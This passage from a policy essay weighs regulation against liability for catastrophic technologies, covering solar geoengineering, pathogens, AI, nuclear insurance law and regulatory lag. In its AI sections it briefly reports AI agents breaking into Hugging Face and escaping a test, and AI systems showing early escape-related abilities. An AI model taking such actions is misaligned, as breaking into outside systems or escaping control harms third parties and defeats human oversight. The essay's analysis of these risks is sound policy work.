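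The strongest evidence against the principle of conformity is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action helped them. That is plausible, but it means that the case for restraint has to be made separately for each field. It is most convincing where one bad decision could outweigh many good ones.

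### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the most developed test case for whether one actor could affect the whole planet. It would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The leading method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread tiny reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions, such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, have a similar cooling effect.

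According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a planetary programme could start to lower the global average temperature within months. But the cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall, and climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. A country that suffered a drought could therefore struggle to show whether the programme or chance had caused it. Stopping the programme could also be dangerous, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two and the warming they had offset would return quickly.

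In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate that cooling the planet by 1°C by 2050 would have a direct cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Major economies could afford this, and potentially so could the largest companies and richest individuals. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates running costs of €10–20 billion a year. The London School of Economics explains that if cooling is cheap enough, a single country or billionaire could set the temperature for everyone, a problem economists call the "free-driver effect".

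Aircraft are a bigger obstacle than money. Horton and colleagues calculated that the programme would have to lift one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, using roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads very high. No such aircraft exists, and the companies able to build them depend heavily on contracts from their governments, so they would be very unlikely to do it against their governments' wishes. That leaves about ten capable states: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could carry on against strong opposition from other countries.

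The authors call their conclusions provisional. They infer the claim about the two superpowers from those countries' economic and military strength, with some support from Cold War disputes over Antarctica, nuclear tests and experiments in space. The claim also concerns an extreme programme that they do not consider sensible. More countries might be able to carry out a smaller one. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* reports that modified aircraft could release the particles over the poles, where a lower altitude is sufficient.

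Nobody could run a global programme in secret. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner designed one that begins with eight aircraft and about 4,000 flights in its first year, and Physics World quotes Smith as saying that even this would be noticed. Wagner thinks dozens of countries could pay for such a programme. But the Centre for Future Generations expects that a fleet for continuous large-scale use would take 10 to 20 years to build, so rivals would have time to object, bargain or threaten. SRM360 also thinks constraints on powerful countries would make acting alone less attractive.

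Private companies have entered solar geoengineering. Luke Iseman's start-up, Make Sunsets, releases balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. He told Noema, in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". Another company, Stardust, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its plan fits the view that only states could deploy the technology at scale. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explored an alternative in which non-state groups launch very large numbers of small balloons. In November 2026, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* reported a researcher's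 finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

International rules on geoengineering are weak. According to Hassan (2024) in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a decision in 2010 that discourages large-scale geoengineering, and they reaffirmed it in 2024. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly adopted neither of the two resolutions on solar geoengineering that countries have proposed there. States must try to prevent significant harm to their neighbours, for instance by assessing the effects and consulting the countries at risk, but the Centre for Future Generations concludes that these duties do not forbid a country from going ahead alone.

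American states have been more active. Since 2023, legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, and Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (University of Houston Law Center, 2026) argues for permits instead, which would still prohibit unauthorised releases but allow supervised research. In Congress, a bill introduced by a Florida Republican would punish weather modification, including solar geoengineering, with up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000 per violation (Bogardus, *Bill would empower EPA to root out climate tampering*, February 2026). None of these measures could stop a foreign government from using aircraft over the tropics for solar geoengineering.

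Solar geoengineering therefore supports the claim that one actor can cause harm on a global scale, but only for one or two very powerful states, and much less for companies or individuals. Other countries would also see the fleet being built and could respond before it had much effect, so solar geoengineering lacks the suddenness that makes prevention so important for other technologies.

### Engineered pathogens

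A pathogen can spread worldwide from a single release because it copies itself. One institution may already have started a pandemic by accident. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950. A virus that had been circulating all that time would have mutated, so most researchers think it came from a stored sample, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. A common estimate of the death toll is 700,000.

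Nobody had engineered the virus that caused the 1977 pandemic, and many older people were already immune to it. A pathogen altered to spread more easily or kill more often could be much worse, though how much worse is uncertain. The 1977 pandemic also shows why intent matters less with pathogens than with most weapons, since they can escape from a careful laboratory as well as a reckless one.

A state could also develop such a pathogen deliberately. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids this but has no system for checking compliance. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that the convention's support unit had three staff, while the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty had about 500. The evidence that a small organisation could cause global harm is stronger for biology than for the other two technologies considered here, although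 no pathogen released from a laboratory is known to have devastated civilisation in Bostrom's sense.

### Advanced AI

A developer could deploy an AI system with the wrong goals. AI could also give many more people the knowledge to make weapons or attack computer networks, which would raise n in the many-actor formula.

The closest thing to an official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its February 2026 edition found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would make escape possible. Experts disagreed about how likely escape was in the future. The report also noted that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop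 biological weapons.

That assessment came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is direct evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents and harm outsiders, but the damage was far from global. OpenAI's later judgement that one of its unreleased models posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk is more worrying, although it concerns the model's capabilities rather than its actions. The claim that one AI developer could cause a global catastrophe is therefore still a forecast, but it has more support than it did at the start of 2026.

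The number of actors depends heavily on what developers release. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But if one of them publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model, and the company cannot undo the release.

### Why lone attackers usually fail

The best-studied group that sought mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult also made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far less destruction than it wanted.

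One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working alongside experts and cannot easily get from written instructions. Another is that difficult projects need teams, and every extra member might quit, make a mistake or call the police. If each member had a 10% chance of giving the plot away, a team of five would have a 59% chance of keeping it secret, while a team of fifty would have only about a 0.5% chance.

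This is a strong objection to the idea that anyone with a grudge could soon destroy civilisation, but it is weaker against insiders. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone, though a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence could not settle the question by itself. AI may also weaken the barrier by answering questions that once required an expert colleague, even if the user still has to do the laboratory work.

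The objection hardly applies to established laboratories, large companies and states, which already have the skills and the teams. A permission system can also reach these actors most easily. Aum's failures therefore weaken Bostrom's Type-1 scenario more than they weaken the case for licensing.

### Better defences

Technology also helps people protect themselves, and Bostrom accepts that an affordable defence can close a vulnerability. Vaccines are one example. Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines for Covid-19 less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. This was much faster than for any earlier vaccine, but the official death toll had already reached about 1.5 million.

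How much this weakens the premise depends on whether the defence is ready in time. Nuclear weapons are more than eighty years old, and no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. A country could in theory counter solar geoengineering by releasing something to warm the planet again, and LSE researchers have studied this possibility with game theory. But two governments pushing the temperature in opposite directions could easily make matters worse. In the three-layer model, better defences mostly strengthen the response layer, so they weaken the case for permits only as far as they are reliable.

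### The historical record

Sceptics can also point out that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. Very few groups have tried to kill on the scale he has in mind.

This is good evidence that p has been low, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which n is much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups have been able to cause a global catastrophe for the past thirty years and none has done so. Those 3,000 group-years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly chance above about 1 in 1,000 for each group. If technology raised the number of capable groups to 10,000, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 each would make a catastrophe almost certain within a year. But the same record is consistent with a yearly chance of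 1 in 10 million each, at which 10,000 groups would cause one catastrophe every thousand years or so.

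## Why liability after the harm deters too little

Lawsuits come after an accident, but a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. This makes liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, the strongest tool of reactive governance. Legal systems rely on it for many everyday risks, such as slippery shop floors and badly made ladders.

### Four factors

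In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

One advantage of liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which tends to know its own plant and staff better than an official does. This advantage shrinks when a hazard is so new that the company does not understand it either. It can reverse when a government knows something that companies do not, such as what terrorists are trying to build.

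Regulation has an advantage over liability when the harm could exceed the company's assets, because the company could not pay for all of it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, and the trust that took over those claims has paid most victims only a small fraction of their value.

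Regulation also has an advantage over liability when a lawsuit is unlikely because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Nobody could easily win damages for Covid-19, for example, while scientists still disagree about where it came from. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear a claim.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Lawsuits require legal fees, court spending and the litigants' time only after someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect the careful and the careless alike. This advantage matters less for catastrophic technologies, because few companies run nuclear plants or train the most capable AI models, and inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the possible loss.

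Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these factors, with liability as the main control on ordinary accidents and regulation as an important control on serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, catastrophic technologies should be regulated too, mainly because nobody could pay for the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise the cost of care plus the expected loss:

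x + p(x)L.

A company with assets A cannot lose more than A, however much a court orders it to pay. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so society gains $5 billion for $2 billion. But a company with $50 billion in assets can pay no more than that in damages, so its expected payment falls only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. It therefore declines to spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion.

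If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion a year to society and still only $0.25 billion to the company. Once the possible loss exceeds a company's assets, a larger loss gives the company no more reason to be careful.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) also multiplies the company's expected payment by q, the chance that someone sues successfully. If q is one half, the precaution saves the company only $0.125 billion.

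The company in the example would need $400 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Some technology companies are worth more than that, so not every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of this size. But much of a company's market value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court awarded damages.

Limited assets also affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. In an example from Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

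### Strict liability or negligence

One proposed fix is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Strict liability means victims don't have to prove which precaution the company should have taken, which is very hard to do when experts don't fully understand the technology. It also makes companies consider the harm they can cause even when they are careful.

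But Shavell found that strict liability gives a judgment-proof company less reason to take care than negligence does. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care isn't liable, while under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely to have to pay. In the example, the $2 billion precaution would save the company its whole expected payment of $0.5 billion under negligence, twice as much as under strict liability. The company would still decline to take the precaution, but it would need $200 billion in assets to change its mind, rather than $400 billion.

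Courts could also raise the amount at stake by making parent companies or other partners liable. Shavell notes that this reduces risk only if those partners have assets and some control over the company. Criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by liability, but he adds that punishments such as prison are costly for society to impose.

### Why insurance only partly helps

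Insurance could in principle close the gap between what a company can pay and the harm it might do. If the company had to insure against the whole $1 trillion loss, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The company would then take the precaution, because it costs $2 billion and saves $5 billion in premiums.

Companies have little reason to buy this much cover voluntarily. If a company has $50 billion in assets and could cause a $1 trillion loss, 95% of its premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. The law would have to require the insurance, as it does for drivers in many countries.

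Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, as Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, it can make companies less careful. If the premium is $10 billion whatever the company does, and the insurer pays for any accident, the company gains nothing by taking care. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $50 billion to protect.

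An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. Much of what matters at an AI developer, such as how quickly staff act on a warning, seems similarly hard to check.

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This does not weaken their incentive to take care, but it excludes small companies whose work would do more good than its expected harm. Shavell therefore concludes that the best minimum is lower than the full harm a company could cause, which only partly solves the judgment-proof problem.

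Insurers must also be willing to sell the insurance. They set premiums from records of past losses, and a technology that has never caused a catastrophe has no such record. American insurers offer at most $500 million per site for a nuclear accident, which would cover 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined liability, compulsory insurance and licensing for nuclear power since 1957. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation to the public and limits what the industry has to pay. Most of the industry and its supporters in Congress had argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit.

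The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for a nuclear accident. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can provide up to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge could bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion per accident, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed the $500 million and $158 million amounts in August 2026.

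For one accident, owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year toward the second layer, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

No American accident has exceeded the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. This supports the argument that the scheme gets money to victims quickly, at least after a small accident.

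A large nuclear accident can cause more damage than the operators' liability limit covers. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radioactive material, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Some countries set far lower limits, such as Argentina, where the Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) lists a limit of $80 million for operators.

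The second layer compensates victims better than it deters carelessness, because the owner of the failed reactor would pay the same amount into it as the owner of any other large reactor. The failed reactor's owner would also lose an expensive plant and face a huge clean-up, which is a strong reason for care. But this reason depends on the value of the plant rather than on the harm to people nearby.

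Critics call the limit a subsidy. The economist Anthony Heyes defended that view in an article for the Cato Institute (2002), when the limit was about $9.5 billion. A representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had told the Senate that there was no federal subsidy because the price of electricity included the cost of the insurance. Heyes replied that the subsidy lay in the insurance that operators did not have to buy. Another defender of the scheme argued that taxpayers had never paid anything above the limit. Heyes answered that if a government paid for his car insurance, he would benefit financially whether or not he crashed.

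Heyes was much less sure how large the subsidy was. One study had estimated up to $33 million per reactor each year, and a correction he co-wrote cut that figure to about a tenth. He distrusted both results because they relied on the premiums insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover to estimate the risk of a huge accident, and he thought insurers did not know that risk either. His own range was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the subsidy could be either minor or decisive.

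Heyes is right that the limit is a subsidy, since it relieves operators of a cost they would otherwise bear, but Congress could still have good reason to keep it. Hou (2023) argues in *Limited Liability* that full liability makes companies more careful but also makes them produce less, so a limit can be worthwhile when outsiders benefit greatly from the product. Someone who values nuclear power for reducing carbon emissions could defend the limit this way. But the limit also gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents. That leaves more of the prevention to the NRC, and Heyes doubted that regulators could do it well.

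### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes the most direct fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He recommends strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities and insurance requirements that rise with the danger. He also wants courts to make developers pay for uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would charge the developer for having risked that catastrophe. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition.

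In the running example, the company can pay only $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss. At a 1% yearly chance, the unpaid $950 billion amounts to an expected $9.5 billion a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 20% chance each year of causing a modest accident. If courts added $47.5 billion in punitive damages to each modest accident, the company would expect to pay the missing $9.5 billion a year. A precaution that halved both chances would then save it an expected $4.75 billion a year in punitive damages and $0.25 billion in liability for the catastrophe. The $5 billion total equals society's gain, so the company would take the precaution.

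The proposal therefore works in theory, and it has the great advantage that the company pays while it still exists and its victims are alive. But it needs enough modest accidents. If they had a 10% yearly chance, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, and the company has only $50 billion. In general, if modest accidents have a yearly chance m and catastrophes a yearly chance p, the company can pay the necessary damages only if

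m/p ≥ (L − A)/A.

Here the right-hand side is 19, so modest accidents would have to be at least 19 times as common as catastrophes. For a $10 trillion loss, they would have to be 199 times as common. The precaution must also prevent both kinds of accident. If it made only catastrophes less likely, the punitive damages would give the company no reason to take it.

Courts would struggle to set the amount of damages. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, but a judge would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe. The damages would vary in proportion to that estimate, and the published limits on the risk from the particle accelerator Posner studied differed by a factor of ten million.

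American law is another obstacle, because the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times compensation. If a modest accident did $100 million of harm, punitive damages would usually stay below $1 billion, far less than the $47.5 billion needed. Congress could not remove this limit by passing a statute.

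### A safe harbour for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes reducing AI developers' liability in return for more oversight. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would have to meet a higher standard of care, but they would have a "safe harbour" from lawsuits under tort law (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that customers did with their models.

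The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an agent escaping from a test. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the break-in, even if OpenAI had held a certificate.

Certification has an advantage over lawsuits because someone checks the developer's precautions before any harm occurs. Ball also wants several private bodies to compete, since he doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. To stop these bodies from competing on leniency, the government could revoke a body's authority, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified.

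The weakness of a safe harbour is that developers choose whether to join, and the judgment-proof problem limits what the protection is worth to them. In the running example, the company's expected payment for a catastrophe is only $0.5 billion a year, so even complete immunity from that claim would not persuade it to accept a certificate that required the $2 billion precaution. Protection from smaller, more frequent lawsuits would make the offer more attractive, so the safe harbour may work well for ordinary misuse. To get the expensive precautions against catastrophe, a government would probably have to make certification compulsory, which would turn it into a permission system.

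### Using liability and regulation together

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows how governments can combine lawsuits with safety rules. Under a negligence rule, companies often cannot predict how much care a court will demand, and this uncertainty can lead them to take too little. A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. Because liability still encourages care, regulators can set this minimum lower than they would if it were the only control.

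Shavell reached a similar result by starting from a different problem, the regulator's limited knowledge. Suppose that half of all laboratories could cause a $10 billion loss and the other half a $40 billion loss, and that spending x million dollars on care reduces a laboratory's chance of an accident from 1% to 1%/(1 + x). The ideal spending is then $9 million for the safer laboratories and $19 million for the more dangerous ones. A regulator who cannot tell them apart would do best to require about $14.8 million from each, so the safer laboratories would spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little.

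Now suppose there is no regulator, but laboratories can afford to pay damages and have a 75% chance of having to pay them after an accident. The safer laboratories spend $7.7 million on safety and the more dangerous ones spend $16.3 million. If a regulator then requires everyone to spend at least $9 million, the safer laboratories raise their spending to their ideal level, while the threat of lawsuits keeps the others at $16.3 million. This combination costs society less than either liability or regulation alone.

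In Shavell's model, adding liability to regulation has no benefit when companies can pay for only a tiny part of the harm. No company then does more than the regulator requires, so the best standard is as strict as it would be without lawsuits. The company with $50 billion in assets could pay for only a twentieth of the $1 trillion loss, so a regulator who wants it to take the $2 billion precaution has to require it. Lawsuits can still make the same company more careful about accidents it could afford to pay for, provided that having a licence does not protect it from being sued.

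## Why institutions fall behind the technologies they govern

To make a company take an expensive precaution, a regulator must get the legal power in time, understand the danger, have enough staff and money to check compliance, and have authority where the company works. Institutions often fall short on at least one of these four requirements, and rough figures exist for each gap.

### Collingridge's dilemma

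In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why even a capable government may act too late. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many companies, workers and customers depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Around 1900, a government could have regulated car exhaust without upsetting many people, but it had no reason to. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust in the 1950s, tens of millions of Americans owned cars.

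The pacing problem, the widening gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law, makes the dilemma worse. A legislature has to hold hearings, negotiate a text and give companies time to comply, which takes about as long for a fast technology as for a slow one. The faster a technology spreads, the less time lawmakers have to act on a harm they have learned about before it becomes too expensive to prevent.

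### Speed

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI, shows how long lawmaking can take. Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
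| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply, without fines for their developers |
| August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules begin to apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are due to apply |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products are due to apply |

The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, took a little over four years, and the full law will have taken more than seven.

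Legislators caused only part of the delay. A company can show that it complies with the high-risk rules by following official technical standards, which the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

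METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, publishes the best-known measure of AI's speed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 3.6 months. If a law takes T months to come into force and time horizons double every d months, they grow in the meantime by a factor of

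2^(T/d).

The length of task the best model can do doubles five times during an 18-month wait, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could do a one-hour task when a parliament passed a law, the best model could do a 32-hour task when the law took effect 18 months later.

This comparison is rough, partly because it depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over 18 months, those rates would multiply time horizons by about 7, 18 and 70. The choice of period seems to matter more than errors in timing the human testers. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for those errors, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

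Progress on these tasks may also be faster than progress on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

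A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean more danger, and a law does not have to change with every doubling. The American drug law of 1938, for example, has applied to kinds of drugs that nobody had imagined when it passed. A law becomes outdated faster if it lists particular products or techniques. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for instance, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one.

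Officials can also act quickly if they already have the legal power. In March 2019, aviation authorities in most of the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash. The speed gap is therefore widest where a government still has to pass a new law, as the United States does for AI.

### Knowledge

Even specialists struggle to tell how capable AI models are. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. By November, METR's estimates for public models had reached 27 hours. That is close to her original prediction,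 but METR had switched to a new, harder set of tasks, so it is still hard to say how wrong she was.

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was wide partly because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Long tasks are also expensive to test on people. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

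A regulator will often know less than METR, because the companies hold most of the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Newsroom America describes the published version as heavily redacted.

Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report accidents and near misses, but few do so reliably. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

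Political pressure can also push officials towards optimistic readings of uncertain evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) gives an example from fisheries. When scientists are unsure how much fishing a stock can survive, politicians tend to favour the higher estimates, which allow a larger catch. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, the ecologists who made this argument, expected overfishing even where laws existed to prevent it. An AI or biotechnology regulator could face the same pressure, since a low estimate of the danger would let a profitable business continue.

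More research will not remove all the uncertainty. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) point out in *A safe governance space for humanity* that the world is too complex for any government to understand fully, and that it reacts to being governed. For example, if a rule applies only to companies above a certain size, some will stay just below that size.

### Staff and money

The Biological Weapons Convention has the best-known shortage of staff and money. In 2022 its member countries agreed to enlarge its support unit from three staff to four. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put its yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Rhodes and Kemp put the budget of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty at about €70 million, more than fifty times as much. Most of the difference comes from inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks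 because talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

National AI testing bodies are larger, but their resources vary widely. In 2025 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff and a yearly budget of almost $1 billion.

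The comparison with nuclear power exaggerates the gap, because there are far fewer developers of frontier AI models than nuclear sites. A hundred specialists could examine a handful of companies quite closely if they had access. But nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant, while the British institute has tested models mainly by agreement with their developers. More money would not give the institute the power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

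Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern internationally. Most of the 24 countries were fairly well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical safety, evaluation and checking compliance. Governments apparently find it easier to create an office with a director and a mandate than a team that can test the most capable models.

### Territory

A catastrophe can cross borders more easily than a regulator's authority can. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, but a developer can avoid most of its rules by staying out of the 27 member countries. Governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 with ten members, which did not include China.

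Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international arrangements for governing eight groups of hazards that could kill at least 10% of the world's population. Nuclear weapons and climate change had many treaties, but most lacked strong enforcement. Solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI had little or no international governance. No central body was responsible for foreseeing these hazards or had the power to coordinate responses to them.

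The governance of asteroid risk was a partial success. Space agencies share their observations, research ways to deflect an asteroid, and report to a UN committee that had 92 member countries, but countries had prepared much less for surviving an impact. No company profits from asteroids or supervolcanoes, yet Rhodes and Kemp found almost no governance of supervolcanoes, so a lack of commercial interest does not by itself make a risk easy to govern. No global organisation was responsible for volcanic risk, and countries did not share a standard scale of alerts.

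The map dates from 2019, so its section on AI is out of date. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Neither organization created an international body that can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

### Ways round the dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma affects some technologies more than others. Parson separates what people know about a risk from how well they can control it, and finds that better control can make up for limited knowledge, and the reverse.

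A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Parson points out that even disruptive innovation does not change the chemical elements, so a new kind of factory may emit a known pollutant. If it does, officials can regulate the pollutant without understanding the whole factory.

Engineers cannot reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster in nuclear power or aviation, but regulators have strong control over both industries. Nuclear power has few sites, and airlines use highly standardised aircraft. Competent organisations run the equipment in both industries, and almost everyone agrees that safety should be strict. Engineers can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which one will matter.

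People can know even less about the effects of scientific research, since an experiment may cause something that has never happened before. But public funders can refuse to pay for the experiment, and the researchers who could run it often know one another.

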